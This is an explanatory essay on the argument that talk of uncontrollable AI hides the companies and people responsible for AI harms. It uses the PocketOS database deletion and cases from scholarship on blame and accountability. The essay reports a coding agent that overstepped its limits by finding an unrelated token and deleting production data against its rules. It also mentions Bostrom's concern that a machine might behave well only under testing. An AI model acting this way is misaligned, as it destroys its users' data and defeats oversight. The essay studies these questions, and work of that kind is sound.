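# The critique that talk of uncontrollable AI hides the people and companies behind AI harms

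## What is the control problem, and what do critics say it hides?

The control problem is how to ensure that a capable AI system does what its makers intend, even when it could do otherwise. Writers on AI safety first worked on it with machines far more capable than people in mind, and many now use it to describe the danger of AI in general. Critics in AI ethics and in science and technology studies (the field that examines how societies make and use technology) argue that this control-problem framing, which treats the danger chiefly as a question of whether humans can control an autonomous system, moves blame and attention away from the companies, states and other organisations whose decisions cause the harm. Defenders reply that why a system acted as it did and who must answer for it are different questions, and that both need answers.

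### One deletion, told two ways

On 24 April 2026 PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its live customer database. Its founder, Jer Crane, told the story in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, with a piece of software as the main character. His version goes roughly like this.

Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers don't use. It ran into a credential mismatch and, without being asked, tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a block of cloud storage. It searched for an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, that deleted the production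 database and the backups in nine seconds. Afterward, it wrote a list of the rules it had broken.

The same event looks different when people are the subjects. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, and PocketOS kept it in a file that the agent could read. Railway's designers had let such tokens control everything in a customer's account. They had given customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through the website, but had left that delay out of the API, which programs use. Crane says they also kept each volume's backups inside the volume itself. Cursor's developers had put a rule against destructive commands in the text that the model reads, but nothing they built stopped this command. PocketOS had no other usable recent copy of its data, so it fell back on one that was three months old.

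Most of this second account comes from the companies themselves. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab conceded that the delay was missing and that the token had too much access. He and Crane disagree on one detail. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway recovered the data within days and extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

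Much of the coverage likewise presented the agent as the main actor. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, called Cursor the "digital culprit". An AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributed the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that the cause was a "rogue customer AI". By calling it a "customer" AI, Cooper associated it with PocketOS rather than Railway, though he then admitted that an old part of Railway's system had lacked the delay.

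Focusing on people does not guarantee accuracy either. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* traced the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. By Crane's account, nobody made that decision. PocketOS left a key unsecured without knowing what it gave access to, which is a different kind of carelessness. An account that mentions only people also omits that no one asked for a deletion and that the agent's written instructions forbade it, which any engineer would want to know.

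### Bostrom's two principal–agent problems

The best-known definition of the control problem is in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who borrowed the idea of a principal–agent problem from economics. Such a problem arises when one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act on its behalf, and the agent has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. John Danaher, reviewing the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gave the example of a buyer who hires someone to view houses. The buyer cannot check how many houses the agent really saw, and the agent, who will never live in the chosen one, mainly wants the fee.

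Bostrom finds two such problems in any project to build a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds human intellect. First, the project's sponsor has to worry that the developers will serve their own interests. Organisations have always faced this problem, and they use tools such as background checks, outside auditors and close oversight to address it. Second, the developers must ensure that the machine, once running, does not harm their interests. Bostrom thinks the familiar tools fail here, because a machine capable of strategy could behave well during testing and differently afterwards. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) also contrasts the two, saying that the first problem arises everywhere, while the second arises only with superintelligence and calls for new techniques.

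When Bostrom sets the two side by side, he uses "control problem" only for the struggle between project and system. Elsewhere in the chapter he uses the term for both, as does *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book. The term has since spread to machines well short of superintelligence. The PocketOS agent is a fair small example, a capable system that did something its users had forbidden when it could have stopped and asked. It is less clear whether the agent was misaligned, meaning that it pursued ends its makers or users did not intend. It seems to have been trying to get a working credential, which PocketOS also wanted, and in its confession it blamed the disaster on a wrong guess that the deletion would affect only the test copy. But the confession is poor evidence. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautioned that such systems produce text from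 patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that an apology does not show they understood what they did.

Bostrom's scheme also makes the critics' complaint precise. The control problem concerns the relation between people and a machine, but much of what went wrong at PocketOS was between people. A small firm relied on two vendors, Cursor and Railway, that knew far more than it did about what their products would permit. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which applies agency law and economics to AI, explains that tighter control over an agent reduces the benefit of delegating to it. PocketOS faced this tradeoff with both vendors as well as with the model, since it had delegated to all three.

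The customers who came to collect their rental cars on the Saturday, and found that the rental firm had no record of them, were nobody's principal. Both of Bostrom's problems treat failure as damage to the principal's interests, so harm to outsiders counts only if the principal happens to care about it. Bostrom does allow the sponsor to be anyone from a single individual to humanity as a whole, and if the sponsor were humanity, harm to these customers would count. But PocketOS and its vendors were ordinary businesses, so the customers were outsiders.

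### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of responsibility, including role, causal and liability responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, his analysis underlies much of the discussion of responsibility and computers. Four senses matter for the critique, and in the PocketOS case they apply to different parties.

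Causal responsibility, the easiest kind to acquire, means having helped cause an outcome. The agent is causally responsible because the database would have survived without its command. Crane is also causally responsible for storing the token, as are the Railway engineers who let the API delete data immediately.

Moral responsibility means being a fit target of praise or blame. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of safety-critical AI, reports the usual view that a causal contribution is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. What a person knew and could control also matters. Crane wrote that PocketOS had no idea the token could delete production data, which makes PocketOS less blameworthy for storing it, though Crane also acknowledged that Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway has less of an excuse, because it had already built an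 undo period into its website, so somebody there had presumably thought about accidental deletion.

Accountability means having to explain an outcome to others and bear consequences for it. Railway published an explanation and changed its product. Crane answered to the rental firms and spent a day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, whose products had selected the command, when it covered the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

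Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or be punished, and it can fall on someone who is not to blame, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's negligence. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. Any claim it brings will depend at least as much on contracts and statutes as on opinions about who behaved worst.

Writers run these senses of responsibility together. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on military teams of humans and AI, reproduces a list from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI that treats *moral* responsibility as a question of who is accountable or answerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the concepts overlap. This confusion makes it easier to move from the true claim that the agent caused a harm to the claim that the agent is to blame for it, which hardly anyone would defend if asked directly. *Unravelling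 Responsibility for AI* (2023) rules out that move by holding that an AI system can be an actor in an account of what happened but cannot be morally or legally responsible for anything.

### The critique as an argument

A commentary from a Washington think tank, Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), contains most of the critique in compact form. Its target is anthropomorphic language, words that describe a machine as if it had human thoughts, wishes or intentions. People choose the training data, the objectives and the setting in which a system runs, it argues, and a company looks less responsible when its system "decided" something than when the company configured and released a product with known limits. Extended from single words to the control-problem framing as a whole, and made as strong as possible, the argument runs:

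1. Every harm that an AI system causes depends on earlier decisions by people and organisations about what to build, what to connect it to, what to permit and what to check.
2. Those people and organisations could have decided otherwise, and only they can answer for the result by explaining it, paying for it or changing what they do.
3. The control-problem framing makes the system the main actor and pushes those decisions into the background.
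4. The public, journalists, legislators and courts have limited attention, and they take cues about whom to hold to account from the way others describe an event.
5. Safety researchers could describe the same technical dangers with the decision-makers left in the sentence, and would lose little by it.
6. Therefore the framing shields those who ought to answer for AI harms, without a benefit that would justify it, and people who want someone to answer should give it up.

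The critique does not depend on a conspiracy. Brookings notes that technology firms have strong incentives to sell their products as intelligent and autonomous, but if the framing has the effect that the fourth premise predicts, it also has that effect when a sincere researcher uses it.

The PocketOS case fits the first two premises well but fits the fourth poorly. Crane's account is about as agent-centred as an account could be, with its "confession" and its stress on the agent's initiative, yet most of his post accuses Cursor and Railway by name. If his language shielded anyone, it shielded PocketOS, whose own choices he treats much more gently. However, one post by an injured party proves little about audiences.

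The main disagreement between critics and safety researchers is over the fifth premise. Abdelwahab explained Railway's new safeguards by saying that agents work from an interpretation of a task, that this interpretation can drift, and that agents tend to keep going after a mistake. Describing the system as an actor in this way led Railway to take on more of the burden. A critic could reply that Railway didn't need a theory of agents to see that an instant, irreversible delete was a bad idea.

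### Four claims to test separately

The argument bundles together four claims that call for different evidence, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

- The language misattributes agency. Evidence about how the systems work bears on this, together with a decision about what "agency" means.
- It changes whom people blame. Experimenters can test this by describing one event in several ways to different readers.
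- It diverts public and political scrutiny. This is a claim about news coverage, legislative time and research money, and it needs a comparison with what would otherwise have received them.
- It helps firms escape liability. Statutes, court rulings and regulators' decisions are the place to look.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions voiced on the Lex Fridman podcast. When they paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about risks to humanity's survival, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, mainly because of different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. This makes it harder to treat the warnings as mere changes of subject, since the speakers give reasons that others can contest. But the study doesn't measure whether the warnings draw attention away from other news, which even a well-reasoned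 warning can do.

On liability, the consultant Markus Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) reports a 25 September 2026 speech by Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission. Ferguson promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it had followed orders. Brinsa observes that PocketOS does not fit this pattern. The agent there broke its written rules, though it never exceeded the access that the token gave it. Ferguson's remarks also express an attitude and do not rest on a statute or court ruling.

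### Is there an agent at all?

Critics who agree on all four claims can still disagree about whether an AI system is an agent. Some say it is not. Brookings leans toward this view, describing AI systems as tools that produce likely outputs without intent or understanding. It argues that saying they "scheme" or "want" implies agency they do not have. On this view, an account of the PocketOS deletion that presents the AI as the actor is false, and naming the people involved corrects it.

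Other critics can accept that an AI may be an agent and still insist that its makers are responsible for what it does. They need agency only in a thin sense, selecting actions that further a goal, which implies neither consciousness nor blameworthiness. Brookings acknowledges that early AI researchers meant something close to this by "agent". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* is consistent with this view, since it includes actors that can never be morally or legally responsible. So is the law on employers, which makes them liable for what employees do at work without treating the employees as tools. On this version of the critique, an account that puts the AI agent first is true but omits the makers, who matter most for accountability.

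Actual incidents are a bigger problem for the version of the critique that denies AI systems are agents. Nobody told Cursor to search for a token or delete a volume; the system selected both steps. The models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 are even harder to reconcile with this version. A critic can reasonably answer that a system can select steps without intending them. But this answer accepts that AI systems are agents in the limited sense of selecting their own steps, and most work on the control problem requires only that.

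Critics who accept that the AI is an agent must explain why its makers and deployers (the organisations that put it to work) should answer for an act they neither ordered nor foresaw. Some philosophers think such cases leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which no human can fairly be blamed. PocketOS is not a very hard case for these critics, because either a token with narrower permissions or a 48-hour delay would have saved the database whatever the agent had selected, and people could have provided both.

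## How did scholars of technology explain the blaming of machines?

Fifty years before a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, scholars were describing how people blame computers to avoid responsibility. Some of the machines they wrote about, such as a Pentagon reporting system and a formula for exam grades, had no agency even in the thin sense. If people can blame a formula, the habit doesn't depend on the machine being an agent, and proving that AI systems are not agents would not end it.

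### Weizenbaum and Winner

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he attacked the belief that technology follows its own course and nobody can stop it. He called this belief "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because people who hold it can stop asking what they are helping to build.

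One of his examples comes from the Vietnam War. The US military bombed Cambodia in secret, and officers had the Pentagon's computers turn true reports from the field into false ones, which senior officials then read and believed. After the deception came out in 1973, Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained of having become a slave to the computers. The computers had falsified the record exactly as people had programmed them to, but Moorer spoke as if they had been giving the orders.

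Langdon Winner, a political theorist, had more sympathy for the feeling that technology is out of control. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he asked what real experience lay behind it. Part of his answer was "reverse adaptation", in which organisations adjust their goals to suit the tools they already have. Another part was that everyone in a large technical system can point to circumstances that excuse them from blame. Winner described the structure of such systems as "vast webs of extenuating circumstances". Many of these excuses are true, so the problem is hard to fix by looking for liars.

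Weizenbaum thought talk of runaway technology was mainly an excuse, while Winner thought it described something real, though people had caused it and could change it. Critics of the control-problem framing still disagree in roughly the same way.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum asked why so often no one takes responsibility when a computer system harms someone, and she named four barriers to accountability. In "Accountability in an Algorithmic Society" (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, reexamined those barriers for machine learning, in which developers train a system on data instead of writing out its rules. They found that all four remained and that most had become harder to overcome.

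- Many hands. When several teams and firms contribute to a system, it is hard to find the person whose mistake caused the harm. Developers now also build on models that other companies have trained, and each of those is itself the work of many hands.
- Bugs. Programmers describe errors as a natural hazard for which nobody is to blame. In 1996 this could look like an obvious dodge. It is more plausible now, because even a good statistical model makes some mistakes.
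- The computer as scapegoat. Once people have one explanation for an injury, they tend to underestimate what other people contributed, and the computer is often the first explanation to hand.
- Ownership without liability. Software firms claim strong property rights in their products while their licence terms disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Some now cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out.

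The barriers also reinforce each other. Suppose a tumour-detection model is 94% accurate, as its makers promised, and it misses one patient's cancer. The makers can say that the model met its specification. If the patient objects that this doesn't excuse the harm to them, the makers can call the miss a bug. Either way, the error rate looks like a fact about the model, although people decided that 94% was accurate enough to release it.

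Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the death but intends nothing. Cooper and colleagues keep the comparison. They allow that a machine learning system may be said to make a choice, but without the deliberate intention that moral agency requires. Their argument therefore still holds if AI systems turn out to be agents in this limited sense.

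They also describe a barrier that was removed. Many computer scientists treated discriminatory outputs as failures that modellers had a duty to correct, and built training methods to do so, when they could have dismissed them as bugs or as an unavoidable property of the mathematics. This counts against the view that studying a system's behaviour distracts from its makers, because here the technical work raised what people expected of the makers.

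### Sociotechnical blindness

The closest forerunner of the present critique is *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017), a paper about fear of uncontrollable AI. Johnson and Verdicchio coined the term "sociotechnical blindness" for overlooking the people and decisions that make an AI system what it is. They point out that before any feared future machine can exist, people will have to decide which research to fund, what hardware to connect to the software, where to use it and who will monitor it. Stories about dangerous AI usually leave these people out. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues made a similar complaint in a 2023 statement.

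Their remedy is partly to change the vocabulary. They call the software, with any hardware it controls, a "computational artefact" and reserve "AI system" for the artefact together with the people and institutions around it. By this definition, an AI system cannot escape human control by itself, because humans are part of it.

Johnson and Verdicchio also trace much of the fear to two meanings of "autonomy". Engineers call an artefact autonomous when its actions depend on what it encounters while running and no human has to step in. Johnson and Verdicchio give the example of a program that buys shares in the best available company. If two companies tie, one version of the program asks its owner to choose, while a more autonomous version breaks the tie itself, perhaps by picking the older company. Neither version wants anything, but autonomy in people means being free to choose and having interests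 of one's own. Johnson and Verdicchio think that when engineers announce an autonomous machine, the public hears this second meaning and expects the machine to pursue its own interests.

Johnson and Verdicchio accuse some writers on AI risk of the same confusion. Steve Omohundro imagined a chess-playing robot that kills a person who tries to unplug it, because it can't play chess when switched off. They reply that such a robot would need sensors and limbs capable of killing, which somebody would have had to install. It would also need the relevant instructions in its software, whether a programmer wrote them or the machine learned them.

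To show that learning machines stay within limits, they cited a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racial slurs from Twitter users but did not learn to get into anyone's online bank account. The point about instructions looks much weaker now, because no designer had listed in advance the commands that the PocketOS agent ran. The point about limbs has held up much better, since that agent could do only what its token and Railway's interface allowed. People still decide what such a system can access, even when they no longer script what it does.

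That restatement implies that the machine does something, and Johnson and Verdicchio soon took a similar position. Their *AI, agency and responsibility* (2018) attributes causal agency to artefacts and intentional agency to humans, and argues that an account of AI in the real world needs both.

### Three ways to move blame

Scholars have since named three mechanisms that misplace blame. They are easy to confuse, but they don't all shift blame in the same direction.

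| Mechanism | Who sheds blame | Who or what receives it | Must anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral outsourcing | The people who built the technology or decided to use it | The technology | No |
| Moral crumple zone | The technology, and with it the people who designed and managed it | The nearest human operator | No |
| Agency laundering | A responsible party that brought in a technology or process | That technology or process | The party must bring it in, but need not foresee the harm |

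The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined "moral outsourcing" in 2018 for the habit of blaming technology for decisions that people make. The notes to an episode of the podcast Future Around & Find Out put her view bluntly: "AI isn't doing anything." On this view, people lay off workers and deny medical coverage, and saying "AI did" it leaves listeners frightened of something bigger and smarter than they are. Naming the builders instead lets listeners tell them that what they built is broken. Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot in a legal dispute, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. Chowdhury's idea is the easiest of the three to apply but the least precise, because it offers no test for telling an evasion from ordinary shorthand.

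In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame moves toward the human operator, which protects the technology's reputation. She took the term from cars, whose front ends fold up in a crash to protect the driver.

Her fullest example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. Two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring such systems. One pilot pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The stall became so extreme that the computer classed its readings as invalid and the warning stopped, so each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. American news reports led with the pilots' confusion and mentioned further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing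 the sensors.

Elish thinks this is more than scapegoating, because the rules had already determined, before the plane took off, who would be at fault. Under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. When the handover itself causes the problem, only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

Elish doesn't claim that operators always get blamed when a machine fails. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and the public heard about it only after nearly two years, when inquiries had already faulted the company. Elish infers that crumple zones are more likely when an accident gets heavy publicity at once and the operator could see that something was wrong.

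The most exact of the three concepts comes from Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). On their definition, a party launders its agency when all five of these conditions hold:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It ensures that something else, such as a process, a person or a machine, helps cause what happens there.
3. It credits that thing with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
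4. By doing so, it obscures its own part in causing the outcome.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for what happened.

Their first example involves a committee rather than a machine. A head of department wants to abolish a field of study but fears the anger of the colleagues who teach it. She appoints a committee whose members she knows will vote to abolish it, and afterwards says that the committee decided. If she had set up the committee because she believed the department should be governed democratically, the first four conditions might still hold, but the fifth would not, since creating the committee would be the only thing she had to explain.

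Rubel and colleagues use the definition to separate two practices at Uber. The company's app reminds drivers when they are close to their daily earnings goal. This may be manipulative, but it isn't laundering, because Uber has said openly why it does it. The app also tells drivers when to expect "surge" prices. Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering because Uber's then chief executive said "the market" was setting the prices, although Uber had designed the system that defines a surge and used it to get drivers onto the road.

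In the committee example, the members are agents in every sense, yet the head of department still launders her agency through them. So whether a company is laundering its agency through an AI system does not depend on whether the system is an agent.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Behind the wheel was a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency.

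The first headlines made the car the subject. One that Elish quotes began "Self-Driving Uber Car Kills Pedestrian". Then video came out of Vasquez glancing down just before the impact, and within days the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault. Two months later, federal investigators wrote in a preliminary report that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that Uber had the Volvo's own emergency braking turned off whenever Uber's software was driving.

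Uber and Vasquez faced very different consequences. Uber suspended its tests and settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. At the end of 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

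Vasquez only partly fits Elish's definition of a crumple zone, which requires that the operator had limited control. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. An attentive driver would probably have been able to stop. But the board also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures, its weak supervision of its drivers and Arizona's poor oversight as contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash, and decades of research show that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely requires them to step in. There was a basis for blaming Vasquez, but Elish's concept still applies because she was the only party on the board's list to be criminally charged.

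The case also complicates Chowdhury's advice. Coverage that made the car the subject did not protect Uber for long, if at all. The company benefited from coverage that focused on one person when it should have looked further. Critics who want coverage to name people therefore have to specify which people.

### England's "mutant algorithm"

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, Britain's government cancelled that summer's exams. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, told England's exam regulator, Ofqual, to issue calculated grades and keep their overall spread close to earlier years'. Ofqual asked teachers to give each pupil a grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. For large classes, it then set the teachers' grades aside and fitted the ranking to the school's past results, so an outstanding pupil at a school with a poor record could get only as high a grade as that record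 allowed. For very small classes, Ofqual kept the teachers' grades, which were usually more generous, and private schools had more small classes.

On 13 August, pupils learned their results in A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. About 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, called the results robust and dependable. Pupils protested, and four days later the government let the teachers' grades stand. On 26 August Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades.

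The formula held national results steady, as Williamson had asked, using the method Ofqual had chosen. It had not mutated, and it was no more an agent than a tax table is, even in the thin sense. Johnson attributed a will to it afterwards, which makes this an unusually clear case of moral outsourcing.

His speech fits the definition of agency laundering almost as well. Ministers were responsible for how pupils got their grades, and they used the formula to help decide them. Johnson vouched for the formula's reliability on the 13th and blamed it on the 26th, which obscured what his own government had ordered. Only the last condition is doubtful, because although his speech gave no proper account, others soon did. On 2 September Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told a committee of MPs that Ofqual had first advised holding socially distanced exams and that Williamson had cancelled them without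 further consultation. Taylor acknowledged that it had been a mistake to think the public would ever accept calculated grades.

The phrase therefore misled few people about the facts, but the officials faced heavier consequences than Williamson, the minister whose instruction they had carried out. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned, and Johnson replaced the education department's top civil servant, while Williamson stayed in office for another year. Collier was not a crumple zone, since she ran Ofqual, which had designed the formula.

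### Latour's objection

Some scholars in science and technology studies do not attribute acts involving machines to people alone. The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued in *Pandora's Hope* (1999) that both sides of the American argument about guns are wrong. Those who say that guns kill leave out the person, and those who say that people kill assume that holding a gun changes nothing. Holding a gun can change a person's goal from hurting an enemy to killing him, and Latour attributes the act to the person and the gun together.

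Nissenbaum and Latour agree that the bullet in her example intends nothing, but they disagree about the shooter's intention. She can treat it as the source of the act, while he treats it as partly a product of the weapon.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) applies Latour's idea to chatbots. When a model declines a request, the refusal draws on its training data, people's rankings of its earlier answers and a written set of principles, and no single contributor could have produced it. The exam results also had several causes. A girl's grade came from an instruction, a formula, her teachers' ranking and the results of pupils who had left the school years before. No minister decided that she in particular should lose her university place. "Williamson marked her down" would therefore be false too, and anyone who believed it would look for a fix in the wrong place.

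Latour's view seems right for explaining what happened, and Elish's account of Flight 447 seems to illustrate it, since the deadly part was how the warning and the pilots' corrections interacted. The view is a much weaker guide to accountability. People and things can share in causing an event, but Taylor, unlike a formula, could appear before a committee of MPs. Elish also regards agency as distributed across such systems, but still thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because holding a machine accountable does nothing for justice.

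Others have built a critique on Latour's side of the argument. *Autonomous systems and their attachments*, a conference panel of the Society for Social Studies of Science, proposed asking what AI is attached to instead of how autonomous it is. Its questions included who will pay for AI's infrastructure and how the world might have to change to accommodate robots. The organisers claimed that technology billionaires like to discuss superintelligence because it lets them avoid such political questions. They offered no evidence for this motive, but their questions don't depend on it, and one can ask them without denying that the machine acts.

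### Workers who answer for AI agents

Elish wrote about cockpits and control rooms. By 2026 researchers were finding people in a similar position at bank counters and in hospital wards. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who now has to check a medical chatbot's advice. When the chatbot recommends a medicine that the patient must not take, the nurse gets the blame for not catching the mistake.

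*From Tool to Agent* (2026), by Christine P. Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee, distinguishes three roles that AI can have at work. As an assistant, it advises someone who still makes the decision and is accountable for it. As a manager, it sets schedules or allocates work, and anyone who departs from its plan has to justify it. As an arbiter, it makes the decision, such as refusing a loan, and leaves a worker to explain it to the customer. The researchers use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for situations in which the worker still has to answer for the outcome although some or all of the authority has moved to the AI.

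According to a blog post, SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), the team interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. One in finance described the arbiter role as being "the person sitting in front of the customer." Such workers wanted explanations they could pass on, and a way to report circumstances the system couldn't take into account, like a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency. Interviews with 16 people chosen for contrast cannot show how common the problem is, and the team did not interview the managers who had bought the systems. But in Harvard Business Review, Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić described a longer field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which also found workers defending AI decisions they had not made.

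Experimenters have begun to test whether observers shift blame onto the nearest person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when a human and an AI are jointly responsible for a moral failure, people shift responsibility onto the human. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divide fault twice, first with the AI as an option and then without it, so that the researchers can see who receives the AI's share. They call this transfer "blame leakage" and connect it to Elish's work.

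This makes a popular remedy, naming a human who is accountable for every decision, look risky. In September 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. According to SmarterArticles, 72% of the 29 who answered agreed, and one called the idea of an autonomous decision maker "blame laundering with better vocabulary". The organisers recommended naming an accountable human and governing the whole system, including the developers who built the agent and the company that deployed it. But a firm can name someone quickly by putting an employee's name on a form. Unless the employee can also question the agent's decisions, overrule them and switch it off, the firm will have made the employee a crumple zone, who takes the blame instead of the machine.

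## What do AI ethics scholars object to in warnings about autonomous AI?

In March 2023 the old complaint about blaming machines became part of a public argument over AI, prompted by an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It said labs were racing to build "powerful digital minds" that not even their creators could reliably control. More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

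As evidence of the risks, the letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the environmental impact and biases of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied with a statement on 31 March.

### From "digital minds" to misplaced accountability

Their argument starts with inflated descriptions of what AI can do. Someone who reads about "digital minds" will tend to imagine a mind behind a chatbot's text. That reader trusts the text too much and starts to treat the system as the one that acts. Accountability then falls on the software, when it belongs with the people who built it. The four scholars wrote that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling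 for a pause on AI development*. By harms they meant the exploitation of workers, the taking of data for the profit of a few firms, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

Gebru made the same link between language and responsibility in an interview with The Markup. She said people should describe the capabilities models have, but she objected to describing them in human-like terms that let companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". This objection doesn't assume that the models' capabilities are small.

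The letter fits the argument only in part, because its signatories described AI systems as minds but also tried to hold the labs to account. They wrote that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They asked for new regulators, independent audits and liability for harm, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. Bender and her colleagues agreed with some of these measures but thought that hype overshadowed them. Settling that claim would require evidence of how the letter affected readers.

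Another passage supports the critics better. The signatories asked for institutions to help society cope with disruptions "that AI will cause", and for time to adapt. This wording treats AI as the cause of the disruptions and leaves everyone else to adjust. The critics replied that they had no duty to adjust to whatever a few privileged people decided to build. They called the race to build larger systems "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive".

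In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. According to PC Gamer, the Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. A donor's interests are a reason to ask who would gain from the proposed remedy, though they don't make the warning false.

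### Gebru and Torres on the language of safety

Gebru developed the complaint in a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres. The paper is about the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that could do almost any intellectual task a person can. In the abstract, they accuse the movement behind AGI of using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

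Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The part about accountability runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies that pursue AGI build "unscoped" systems, which have no defined set of uses.
2. Nobody can design proper tests for a product without knowing what people will use it for, so these systems are already unsafe.
3. The companies describe their systems as akin to humans and present the whole project as a matter of safety, which turns attention to a future catastrophe.
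4. They can then call themselves safety organisations while they avoid answering for the harm they do to workers and users now.

Gebru and Torres's claim about testing is largely right. A kettle maker can test nearly everything people do with kettles, but Cursor's developers could not have tried every file and key that a customer might leave within a coding agent's reach. Testers can still check for particular dangers, such as a model deleting things without permission, without a full list of uses. This supports the conclusion that unscoped systems are harder to test, but not the stronger one that Gebru and Torres draw.

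The claim that talk of safety helps companies evade responsibility is more doubtful. A company that warns that its product could escape control has shown that it foresaw the danger, which should make it more blameworthy if something goes wrong. A defender of Gebru and Torres could reply that the company usually warns about a future machine, while the harm comes from the one it already sells. People don't learn from a warning about extinction that a chatbot's makers underpay the workers who label its training data.

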